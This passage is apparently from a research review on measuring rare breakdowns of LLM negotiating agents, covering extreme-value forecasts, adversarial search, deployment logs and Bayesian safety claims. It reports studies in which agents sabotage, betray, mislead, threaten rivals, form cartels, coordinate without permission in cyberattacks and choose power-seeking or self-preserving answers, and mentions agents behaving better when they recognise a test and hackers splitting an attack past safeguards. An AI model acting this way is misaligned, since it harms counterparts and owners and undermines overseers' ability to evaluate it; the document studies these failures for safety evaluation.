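The three-stage example shows the same effect. If each encounter starts afresh and can run through all three stages, the chance of a threat being carried out in 100 encounters is about 0.1%. If each encounter instead gives a continuing dispute one chance to move to the next stage, and the dispute never moves back, the chance is about 30%. A company could reduce this risk by clearing grievances between encounters or having a person settle open disputes, without making its agents more peaceful.

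These figures depend on assumptions that the clean record doesn't test. The agent must be no more likely to pass a milestone in use than from the testers' prepared starting point, whatever has happened before, and it must be unable to skip milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example in which a hidden condition decides every attempt in a campaign. If the condition holds 1% of the time, each of two milestones seems to have a 1% success rate, but the agent passes both 1% of the time, rather than the 0.01% found by multiplying the two rates. A software update that made an agent hostile in all its dealings would likewise make a bargaining test underestimate the failure rate.

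### Extrapolating from the most dangerous scenarios

Among 1,000 scenarios that all ended in agreement, some may have come much closer to breakdown than others, and the pattern among the closest may indicate what to expect from 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make forecasts of this kind for harmful answers, using the probability that a given prompt produces one. This probability corresponds to b(s), the breakdown probability in scenario s.

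They turn each probability into a score,

ψ(s) = −ln(−ln b(s)),

which rises as b(s) rises. Extreme-value theory describes the largest values in big samples, and for one common family of distributions it predicts a straight line among the highest scores:

ln(share of scenarios that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + c.

Jones and colleagues fit a and c to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the line is instead drawn through just two points, with 1 scenario in 100 having a breakdown probability above 0.01% and 1 in 1,000 having one above 0.1%. Between those points, −ln b(s) falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Because the line is straight, −ln b(s) keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in scenarios.

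| Scenarios met | −ln b(s) for the worst one | Its forecast breakdown probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude 3-generation models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so a minority of forecasts must have been very wrong. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

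They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no tested prompt raised the probability of such an answer above 50%, their forecasts of the highest probability across a larger set of prompts were off by an average of 14 percentage points. This test is closer to the bargaining problem because nobody wrote the prompts to cause harm. But a multiple-choice answer may not match what an agent does in a real dispute.

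Applying the method to negotiations requires an estimate of b(s) for each of the most dangerous scenarios, and measuring a probability of 0.01% by replaying a scenario takes tens of thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by using the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can compute in a single pass, but there is no such sentence for breakdown. Angell and colleagues suggest their importance-sampling estimates as a better input, and splitting within each scenario might serve the same purpose.

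Angell and colleagues also make a more modest prediction, which doesn't extend any line. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, the chance that n new prompts include one above τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the other 70% well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts, and the test provides little evidence about new kinds of request. The formula also gives a risk of zero for any τ above the highest probability in the tested set, although a tester worried about rare breakdowns needs estimates for those values.

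### When breakdown has a second cause

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that the tail is smooth: scenarios too rare to appear in the test continue the pattern of the worst ones that did. They expect this partly by analogy with training loss, which tends to fall along a regular curve as developers use more computing, because picking the worst of n prompts is, like training, a kind of optimisation. They also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they didn't test what happens when the two differ.

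Even without such a difference, the forecast would be wrong if some breakdowns had a separate cause. Suppose the probabilities in the table come from price disputes between stubborn agents, but 1 scenario in 20,000 contains a contract clause that the agent misreads as an order to lock its counterpart out, and that it always obeys. A test of 1,000 random scenarios has a 95% chance of containing no such clause. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from price disputes, and the forecast breakdown probability for the worst of 100,000 scenarios is 2.1%. But about five of those scenarios would break down every time.

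Checking that the ten points lie on a straight line wouldn't reveal the problem, because the line describes price disputes correctly. Splitting would also miss it if closeness were measured by the gap between offers. The tester would need about 60,000 random scenarios for a 95% chance of including the clause at least once.

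## Adversarial search for breakdown scenarios

A tester who suspects that certain contract clauses make an agent lock out its counterpart can write scenarios with those clauses instead of waiting for one to turn up among 60,000 random scenarios. Adversarial search automates this with a program that proposes scenarios, has the agents play them, and uses the results to choose the next ones. In a few dozen runs, it can find a failure that occurs about once in 100,000 random scenarios. But the scenarios it tries are not a random sample, so the share that break down isn't an estimate of the breakdown rate.

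### What the search varies and maximises

The search might vary the stakes, either side's private limit, the deadline or the counterpart's strategy. Its simplest goal is the scenario with the highest breakdown probability,

max b(s) over all s in S,

where S is the set of scenarios that the tester accepts as possible.

If the search maximises the share of runs without a deal, the quickest way to succeed is to set the seller's limit above the buyer's, so that every run ends in a correct refusal. Scoring by regret avoids this problem. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) searches for weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football, and scores each situation by regret, meaning how much worse the program did than it could have done. For a seller with a limit of 60 and a buyer with a limit of 80, no sale means a joint regret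 of 20. With the limits swapped, the regret is zero, so a search that maximises regret does not favour such cases. The method also collects many different bad situations, which helps when an agent can fail in several ways.

A judge model's mistakes cause a similar problem. If the judge misreads some polite refusals as threats, the search may soon return mostly such refusals, so a person has to read what it finds.

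Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, chose a different goal. They point out that a search with enough freedom can almost always reach a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, for example, and you could do nothing about it. They therefore look for the most likely route to failure. In a negotiation, that would mean choosing the breakdown with the largest

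Σ log p(counterpart's turn | talks so far),

where p comes from a model of how ordinary counterparts behave. A counterpart that threatens arson might end the talks every time, but this search would prefer one that stubbornly repeats its last offer.

### Aircraft, cars and a simulated body

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. Their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generators, which determined how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends searching over seeds when the simulator is complicated. Every failure found this way is one the simulator could have produced by chance.

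The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters, roughly a thousand times the ordinary rate. That rate comes from another version of the software, which had near-collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, based on about 6 million encounters from the same traffic model. Lee and colleagues also judged some of the 18 very unlikely in practice, such as one where one aircraft turned hard while the other descended fast.

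A search learns faster when runs that don't fail are scored by how close they came to failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, varied pedestrians' movements and sensor errors as a simulated car approached a crossing. Runs without a collision received a penalty that grew with the final distance between car and pedestrian. The search exploited a flaw in the driving software, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. A search for bargaining breakdowns could use the same measures of closeness as splitting, but it would run the same risk of missing breakdowns that come without warning.

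Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, recorded only whether each episode failed. In the median case their simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, which gave them almost no falls to learn from. They trained a predictor on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and then started the final agent from the positions with the highest predicted risk. This method found a fall in 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For a simulated racing car, it found a failure in five episodes, about 198 times fewer.

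The same predictor gave a much smaller saving when it was used to estimate the failure rate, with results reweighted to the original probabilities. Estimating the humanoid's true rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold saving. To estimate a rate, the search has to cover all the weak spots rather than find just one.

Developers of negotiating agents can also learn from the failures of earlier versions. But the method assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways, and training can remove one kind of failure while leaving another. Uesato and colleagues also tried simply replaying situations that had caused falls during training. This often worked better than random testing, but one humanoid agent had learned to handle all of those situations and still fell in others.

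### Searches with language-model agents

The closest published work on LLM agents is *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026), which describes a system that designs games to bring out a chosen behaviour. Given a description such as "sabotage", an LLM picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones, and changes the rules, the opponents or the tested model's instructions. To encourage betrayal, for example, it might add an unusually trusting opponent that commits first.

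Five models played 204 of these scenarios three times each and were told to play to win. They attempted sabotage in 43% of plays and betrayal in 50%. At least one model attempted sabotage in 24 of the 33 sabotage scenarios. These games are much more competitive than most business negotiations. Sabotage also includes blocking an opponent's opportunities, which is sometimes close to normal play.

Across 60 scenarios with a matching unaltered game, the changes raised attempts at the target behaviours by an average of 10.9 percentage points. The rise for sabotage was 16 points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 32. For betrayal it was 9.4 points, but the interval ran from −15 to 32, so the changes may have had no effect. A counterpart's strategy can matter a great deal. In a game about contributing to a common fund, the tested model's attempts to mislead the other players rose from 2 of 12 plays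 to 8 of 12 when those players began to give more after it had twice given generously.

Designing the scenarios cost about $210 per behaviour, excluding the cost of running them. Gu and colleagues also tried to predict attempts from the written rules, which could make a search much more efficient, as Uesato and colleagues' predictor did. On 16 unseen games, their best predictor had an average squared error of 0.197, against 0.214 for always guessing the overall frequency. With so few games, this small improvement could be due to chance.

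Petri, a widely used auditing tool, is less specialised. An auditor model invents a situation and plays every role except that of the tested model, and a judge model scores the result. Petri was designed for exploration, but researchers have since extended it to measure how often behaviours occur. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that the behaviours the auditor elicits can depend on the background material it receives. The measured frequency of a behaviour therefore depends on the auditor as well as the tested model.

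Other searches change how the counterpart behaves. *EvoEmo* (2025) evolves the emotional strategy of an LLM agent in price negotiations so that it bargains more successfully. A tester could use the same method but keep the strategies that lead to breakdown.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) shows how such a search can go wrong. The search evolved written rules for a hostile group of agents and scored them from 0 to 1 by how badly the other group did. The score peaked at 0.87 in the fifth generation and fell to 0.51 by the thirtieth, and a simple hand-written adversary did better throughout. The paper attributes the decline partly to noise from scoring each candidate on only two plays, and recommends at least five. The LLM that rewrote the rules also kept adding productive rules, although the starting rules forbade them.

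### Checking what the search finds

The first check is whether the agents could have avoided the breakdown. If the tester set both private limits, this takes a short calculation. Yao and colleagues built a stricter check into their resource-sharing test. They used a program to adjust random projects until the two agents' interests clashed by a chosen amount. At the strongest setting, the best joint reward was half the sum of what each agent could have earned alone. The researchers then kept only scenarios that every model could solve by itself in one attempt with full information, so failures in those scenarios come from the interaction rather than from the difficulty of the problem.

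Comparing an agent with an older one can also show that a failure was avoidable. Lee and colleagues ran a second search for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor did not. A company could run a similar search before replacing its negotiating agent.

The counterpart has to behave plausibly too. When Gu and colleagues scripted their opponents completely, human reviewers judged only 13 of 30 episodes realistic. When they scripted only the crucial moves and let an LLM handle the rest, the figure rose to 29 of 30. In one game, however, a tested model misread the number of players in a space as a payoff and wrongly concluded that its ally had betrayed it. A tester would need to decide whether a breakdown caused by such a misunderstanding reflects a fault in the agent or in the scenario.

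A search also picks out scenarios that broke down by chance. Suppose it tries 1,000 scenarios twice each, and all of them have a breakdown probability of 10%. About ten will break down both times and look like certain failures. The tester therefore needs to replay each selected scenario and exclude the runs that led to its selection. If 15 of 30 fresh runs break down, the estimated probability is 50%, with a 95% interval from 31% to 69%. Three plays per model, as in Gu and colleagues' test, are enough to show that a behaviour occurs but not how often. Even if a model attempts the behaviour in all three plays, the result is consistent with a true rate of 37%.

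Replaying the identical scenario won't show how general the fault is. For AI agents in general, *ProbeAgent* (2026) writes new tests that change the context but keep the suspected cause. Across 22 agent configurations, it collected 1,244 explained failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. For the lockout clause, a tester could put the same wording into a lease, a supply contract and a software licence. If the agent locks out its counterpart each time, the tester has found a class of dangerous scenarios rather than a single example.

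### From one breakdown to a rate

A single confirmed breakdown refutes the claim that an agent never breaks down, as long as the claim covers that scenario. A few well-chosen runs can therefore disprove a claim that millions of random runs might leave unresolved, but they cannot prove it true.

For a limit above zero, the tester also needs to know how common the scenario is. If scenarios of kind s make up a share π(s) of all encounters, they contribute

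π(s) · b(s)

to the breakdown rate. A scenario that fails half the time and arises once in 100,000 encounters adds 1 in 200,000. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, that uses up a twentieth of it. If the same scenario arises once in 1,000 encounters, it adds 1 in 2,000, and the agent's rate is at least five times the limit however well it does elsewhere.

The share π(s) has to refer to a class, such as all contracts with a lockout clause, because the exact text the search found will probably never occur again. The breakdown probability then has to be an average over that class, and the worst example found will overstate that average.

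With several classes that don't overlap, the contributions add up:

b ≥ Σ π(s) · b(s).

Adding up the probabilities of the failing scenarios that the search finds gives a lower limit on the breakdown rate, but not an upper one, because the sum leaves out every failure the search missed. Counting the failing scenarios doesn't show how common breakdowns are, because 500 of them may all come from one rare clause.

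### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the other 82 encounters were safe or their search had missed a possible near-collision. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that searches over inputs to Wu and Hilton's small language models often found no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimated their probabilities as zero, although the true probabilities were higher.

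How much a failed search should reassure anyone depends on how it performs on other systems. Kaur uses two rates: q₁, the probability that the search finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀, the probability that it finds one in a safe system. "Safe" here means that the failure rate is acceptable, not that it is zero, so a good search may still find something. The evidence from one failed search, in bits, is

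log₂[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

Each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a search that finds no breakdown gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 results without a failure to match that, if the failure rate is either one in 1,000 or half that.

The last two columns below assume that the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the search.

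| Finds a failure in unsafe systems | Finds a failure in safe systems | Evidence from one failed search | Chance of being unsafe after a failed search | Chance of being unsafe after a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.99 bits | 34% | 98% |

A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a search informative. The searches in the first three rows all find 90% of unsafe systems, but the third can't distinguish them from safe ones. A find by the search in the last row is strong evidence that a system is unsafe, but finding nothing is only weak evidence of safety, because that search misses half the unsafe systems.

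These figures apply to whole campaigns. A search that tries 100 scenarios, each based on the results of the last, counts as one trial, and Kaur warns that counting it as 100 is the easiest way to exaggerate the evidence. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared results. Even then, repeating the method adds little if it always misses the same kinds of fault.

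Kaur proposes measuring q₁ by running the search on a model known to have the fault. For bargaining, a developer could train 20 agents to break down under conditions that the searchers don't know, and mix them with 20 agents without the fault. Suppose the search finds a breakdown in 18 of the faulty agents and 2 of the others. The estimates are then 90% for q₁ and 10% for q₀, but with so few agents, q₁ could be as low as 72% and q₀ as high as 28%. At those values, a search that finds no breakdown gives only 1.3 bits of evidence against the fault.

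The comparison group is the harder part, because someone has to establish that its members have an acceptable breakdown rate. Simple scripted bargainers might work, since a tester can calculate exactly when they fail, but a search may perform differently on them than on an LLM. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. If the real agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its q₁ will be lower than the practice agents', so a failed search is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

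### When counterparts choose the situation

Worst cases can badly distort the picture of ordinary risk. AI agents attempted sabotage in 43% of plays, for example, but the designers built those games to encourage it. Gu and colleagues caution that results from games may not carry over to real settings. The swerving car also illustrates a problem with Kaur's two rates. If the search may create any situation, it will succeed against nearly every system, safe or unsafe, and the tester will learn almost nothing about the one under test. On this view, a tester should search only among situations that ordinary use produces, as Uesato and colleagues did by using only the starting conditions from their agents' training.

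That restriction assumes that situations arise by chance, but a counterpart can create them. In the earlier example of the one-minute deadline, the breakdown rate was 1 in 20,000 because counterparts rarely set that deadline. With a counterpart that always sets it, the rate is 1 in 20.

A counterpart can choose its deadline, its threats and its wording, but not the market price or the other side's private limit. If c stands for what it chooses and u for everything else, the highest breakdown rate it can cause is

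max over c of Σ π(u) · b(u, c), summed over u.

Picking the worst value of u as well would overstate the danger even from a hostile counterpart, while averaging over c would understate it. For agents that deal with strangers, this mixed measure seems a better basis for a safety limit than either extreme.

The counterpart's reason for doing this still matters. A breakdown leaves every party worse off than some available outcome, so most counterparts have no reason to want one. They may cause breakdowns anyway, for instance if setting short deadlines wins them better terms in the other 95% of negotiations. Others, such as a competitor taking part in the talks, may want the talks to fail.

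*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) tested that last case. Five LLM agents negotiated over five issues, and a deal needed four votes. One agent had a secret goal of preventing agreement. Every game had a deal acceptable to the other four, who could pass it without the saboteur. Over 200 games per model, talks failed 53% of the time with Gemini-2.5-Flash and 58.5% with Grok-4.1-Fast, but only 5.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 4.5% with GPT-5.4-Mini. However, in 14.7% of the deals GPT-5.4-Mini agents reached, a party accepted less than its own minimum.

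These failures are bargaining breakdowns only among the four honest parties, since the saboteur achieved its goal. Two of the four unintentionally helped it, because they had instructions to bargain hard and often refused acceptable offers. In later games, agents kept trust scores for one another and usually identified the saboteur within a few games. The scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate, but for Grok, scores with explicit advice on how to use them raised it by up to 23 percentage points over agents with no scores.

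The saboteur's skill also mattered. In the same setting, honest Grok agents identified a Gemini saboteur 9.5 percentage points more often than they did a Grok one. A breakdown rate measured against one hostile counterpart may therefore underestimate the rate against a more capable one.

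## Records from deployed agents

Records from deployed agents cover negotiations with real counterparts, whereas testers have to guess which counterparts an agent will meet and how hard they will bargain. The records can also include kinds of disputes that testers didn't think of, and a popular agent could take part in more negotiations in a week than most tests contain. But the owner may not know how many negotiations took place or how many broke down unnoticed, and the agents and their counterparts change while the records accumulate.

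### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a published field record of agents bargaining with one another. For one week, 69 of the company's employees each had a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, who later met to exchange the goods. In the main run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listings. Three parallel runs with the same people brought the total to 782 deals.

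A listing isn't a negotiation, so dividing 186 by 500 doesn't show that more than 60% of the listings ended in breakdown. Some items may have attracted no interest, or the interested buyers may have already spent their money. If the owner's lowest price was above what anyone would pay, the agents were right not to make a deal. Popular items can also sell and still produce failed talks. In one run, several agents bid for a lab-grown ruby, and all but one left without it. Those failed talks were not breakdowns, because a sale to a losing bidder would have left the winner worse off.

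Counting breakdowns would require a log entry for every pair of agents that discussed a trade. Each entry would have to show how the talks ended and each side's limit at the time, including the buyer's remaining money and any rival offers. Anthropic collected some of this information when it asked people beforehand about their prices, but its account reports sales and not failed talks. The rule of three doesn't apply to the 186 deals because a list of completed deals can't contain a breakdown. No other published field record seems to give an agreement rate.

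Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold, but dominant agents in the MIT competition had more impasses. The two results may be compatible, because a seller who drives away one buyer in an open market can still sell to the next, and the sales figures would not include the failed talks.

### Getting the endings right

Even a complete list of negotiations is misleading if it records the wrong outcomes. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 free-form negotiations that a simple program sorted into agreements and failures. The program recorded three failures, but when the researchers read those three, they found that two were actually agreements. The program had missed one of these because the word "ACCEPT" was not on a line of its own. Correcting both errors lowered the failure rate from 10% to about 3%.

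Technical faults can also look like deadlock. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which one model forfeited a negotiation three days in a row because all its attempts to reply timed out or hit a server error. Such a forfeit counts as a breakdown if a deal was possible, even though a faster server might have prevented it.

An agreement can also fail after it is made. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, 75% to 83% of the deals that agents committed to counted as completed, and an inspection rejected another 13% to 17%. A log that ends with the agreement would leave out any dispute over delivery.

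In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that decides when a self-driving car needs to intervene. They show that a log which records failures but not their type can lead even an analyst who tries to be cautious to dangerously overestimate the software's reliability. Ideally the log would also record the software version, the inputs and the conditions for each decision. A negotiating agent's log would need to distinguish deadlocks from threats carried out.

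Interventions also hide what would have happened without them. If a car brakes and no crash follows, it may not have needed to brake. Likewise, if an owner steps in to settle a dispute, nobody knows whether the agents would have settled it themselves. Salako and Muhammad describe researchers who use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened, and a firm could replay the talks from the point where the owner stepped in.

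Many owners will hear about breakdowns only through complaints. If one breakdown in ten leads to a complaint, 30,000 encounters without a complaint provide about as much evidence that breakdowns are rare as 3,000 checked encounters without a breakdown.

### What incident reports establish

In August 2026, Anderson reviewed three incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. In two of them, agents taking cybersecurity tests coordinated without permission. One group attacked another company, and the other incident included pressure on a software maintainer to accept malicious code. In the third, human hackers got an attack past the safeguards by splitting it into harmless-looking tasks for several agents.

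Such reports prove that a kind of failure can happen, and often show how it happens. For example, some agents in the attack on the company reasoned that they should continue because others were already taking part.

The agents were cooperating in all three incidents, so none was a bargaining breakdown. Anderson's examples of conflict come from experiments, including one in which Claude agents fought over a shared machine. The lack of conflict incidents might be because conflict is rare, or because failed negotiations seldom make the news.

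The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many encounters passed without incident or how many incidents went unnoticed. In the attack on the company, the developer had removed the agents' first message board without realising what it was. The developer had also turned off its monitoring for those tests and used models with weakened refusals, so even a complete count would give a rate only for those conditions.

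It isn't clear how to count the failures either. Copies of one model tend to fail together, as Anderson also argues, so an incident involving hundreds of agents could count as one failure or as hundreds.

If the number of encounters is known, confirmed incidents give a lower limit on the rate. For example, 20 confirmed fights in ten million encounters mean that at least 2 encounters in a million ended in a fight.

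### How confidence grows

Suppose a firm has a reliable log of 3,000 encounters, and its agent carried out no threats in any of them. Before the agent went into use, the firm thought it equally likely that the rate was zero or 1 in 1,000. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the worse rate after the clean record:

0.5 × 0.999^3,000 / (0.5 × 0.999^3,000 + 0.5) ≈ 4.7%.

The answer depends heavily on what the firm believed at the start.

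| Probability of the worse rate beforehand | After 3,000 clean encounters |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

The result also depends on which rates are compared. If the worse rate is 1 in 10,000 instead, the same record lowers the probability of that rate only from 50% to 43%.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how much a strong prior belief can reduce the testing needed. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is as safe as the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a death. Someone who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer needs only 69 million, but that prior confidence is difficult to justify.

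Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that doubt about a safety claim can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose a developer claims a breakdown rate of 1 in a million, but there is a 10% chance that the rate is really 1 in 100. The risk of a breakdown in the next encounter is then about 1 in 1,000. A thousand encounters without a breakdown would almost rule out the rate of 1 in 100. If the alternative rate were instead 1 in 10,000, the same thousand encounters would reduce its probability only from 10% to about 9%.

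### Starting from a probability of faultlessness

Few firms could justify a probability for every possible breakdown rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use only the probability P that the software has no fault of the relevant kind and so can never fail in that way. This approach, known as conservative Bayesian inference, makes the worst possible assumption about everything else.

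They prove that the worst case puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q. After n clean encounters, the probability of t more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n + t)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n],

and the method uses the q that makes this as low as possible. A very high q isn't the worst, because the clean record would almost certainly have exposed it, and a very low q does little harm. With P at 50%, 3,000 clean encounters behind it and 3,000 to come, the worst q is about 1 in 3,400. The agent then has at least an 83% chance of getting through without a breakdown. The observer with no prior opinion in Littlewood and Strigini's earlier example would have said 50%.

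Bishop and colleagues calculated how large P must be for a given level of confidence. Applied to a record of 3,000 clean encounters, their figures are:

| Further encounters | P needed for a 95% chance of no breakdown |
|---|---|
| 120 | 7% |
| 600 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 82% |
| 15,000 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

The record provides most of the confidence for 120 further encounters, but for 300,000 it adds almost nothing to what the firm already believed. Rapid growth in use makes this worse. If the number of encounters doubles every month, next month will bring about as many as all the previous months combined, so P has to be about 82% just to cover that month.

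An assumption that sounds pessimistic can produce too much confidence. If the firm assumes that a faulty agent would break down half the time, ten clean encounters would raise the probability that the agent is faultless from 50% to 99.9%. The worst q also depends on what the firm is calculating, so the value that gives the lowest chance of future success can't be reused to find, say, the probability that the agent is faultless.

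Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, explain why it is useful to estimate the probability that an agent is faultless. An agent with a breakdown rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million encounters without a breakdown, whereas one that is 90% likely to be faultless has at least a 90% chance of never breaking down. They consider claims of probable faultlessness plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a specific failure that a proof rules out. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that good development practice is evidence of faultlessness and not of any particular failure rate. They also complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

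LLM agents are complex. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes that the machine-learning software in self-driving cars is certain to have faults, and the same assumption seems right for an agent's bargaining skills. P could still be high for a narrower kind of failure. For example, a short program that stops the agent from paying more than its owner's limit might well be faultless at that task, although it wouldn't prevent deadlocks.

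Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing a breakdown rate of zero with a very low one. If the firm is confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the risk of a breakdown hardly matters over the next 1,000 encounters. But over 100,000 encounters, an agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only a 37% chance of avoiding a breakdown.

After a single breakdown, the probability that an agent is faultless falls to zero. Bishop and colleagues accept this for systems that should have no accidents early on, but an acceptable agent can break down early by chance. The approach therefore suits sabotage and carried-out threats better than deadlocks, which are often common enough to count.

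### After an update

Updates can make behaviour better or worse. Anderson describes training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. In a simulated business contest, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed the training. Records from before, during and after that training would each have been misleading about how the next version would behave.

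*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to support claims about a machine-learning component with data from earlier versions, because the models are so hard to explain. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, allow partial credit. Let φ be the firm's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true rate. As the old clean record grows without limit, the firm's confidence that the new version meets a limit m approaches

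φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − m)^n].

Here n is the number of clean encounters with the new version, and ε is a rate below m that the firm already thought each version would probably achieve. When n is zero, the formula gives φ, so if a firm is 90% sure the update did no harm, the old record can guarantee at most 90% confidence in the new version, however long that record is.

With m at 1 in 1,000 and ε at 1 in 10,000, the new version needs about 830 clean encounters to reach 95% confidence. If the firm ignored the old record and started with 80% confidence that the rate was no higher than ε, it would need about 1,730, so even an endless old record saves only about 900 encounters in this example.

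The condition on φ is strict. It would hold if the firm left the agent unchanged and added a safeguard that could only block harmful actions, because the old version would also have carried out any threat that the new one did. It might not hold for deadlocks, because blocking an action can end talks that were heading for a deal.

If the firm knows only that 90% of retrained agents are no worse than their predecessors, a longer clean record for the old agent can reduce confidence in the new one, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show. The longer record suggests that the old agent was better, and a better agent is harder to match. In one of their examples, confidence starts to fall after about 500 million clean trials.

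The firm also takes a risk if it uses everything it believes about the old version as its starting belief about the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can make predictions too optimistic even if the new version is certain to be better. A clean record quickly rules out high failure rates, but the new version's remaining faults may be too rare to show up.

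An agent's record can become weaker evidence when its counterparts change, even if the agent stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car with a clean winter record that is about to drive in summer. There was reason to expect summer to be no worse, because dangerous conditions made up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones in the paper's example.

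For a negotiating agent, conditions may get worse instead. Suppose 1% of counterparts in the 3,000 clean encounters set one-minute deadlines. The record then includes about 30 such encounters, too few to rule out a breakdown rate as high as 9.5% under a deadline. If other firms discover that deadlines win better terms and the share rises to 20%, those encounters alone could bring the overall breakdown rate to 1.9%, which is 19 times the 0.1% upper limit that the full record seemed to establish.

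## Whether a hard constraint can be verified

A developer's promise that its agent will almost never break down could mean that the agent never breaks down, that its breakdown rate is below some limit, or only that it breaks down less often than another agent. Testing can disprove the claim that an agent never breaks down, but can't confirm it. Testing can support a claim that the rate is below a limit, if the limit isn't too low. It can also support a comparison between two agents, but that doesn't show that either is safe.

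### Three claims

No number of clean runs can confirm that breakdowns never happen, because some rate above zero always remains possible. After 30 million clean runs, the rate could still be 1 in 10 million.

Analysing the agent instead of running it doesn't solve the problem in general. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider agents that can run programs. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. A checker can predict whether the agent will do harm only if it can predict whether the first program finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, but the answer could still take more computation than any computer can perform. Franco and Gershenson also show that agents which are provably safe alone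 can be unsafe together, so proving that each agent in a negotiation is safe doesn't prove that the negotiation is.

These results rule out a method that works for every agent, but they don't rule out a proof about a particular one. Such a proof would be much harder for "never breaks down" than for a simple property such as "never pays above the owner's limit", because a breakdown depends on what both sides do.

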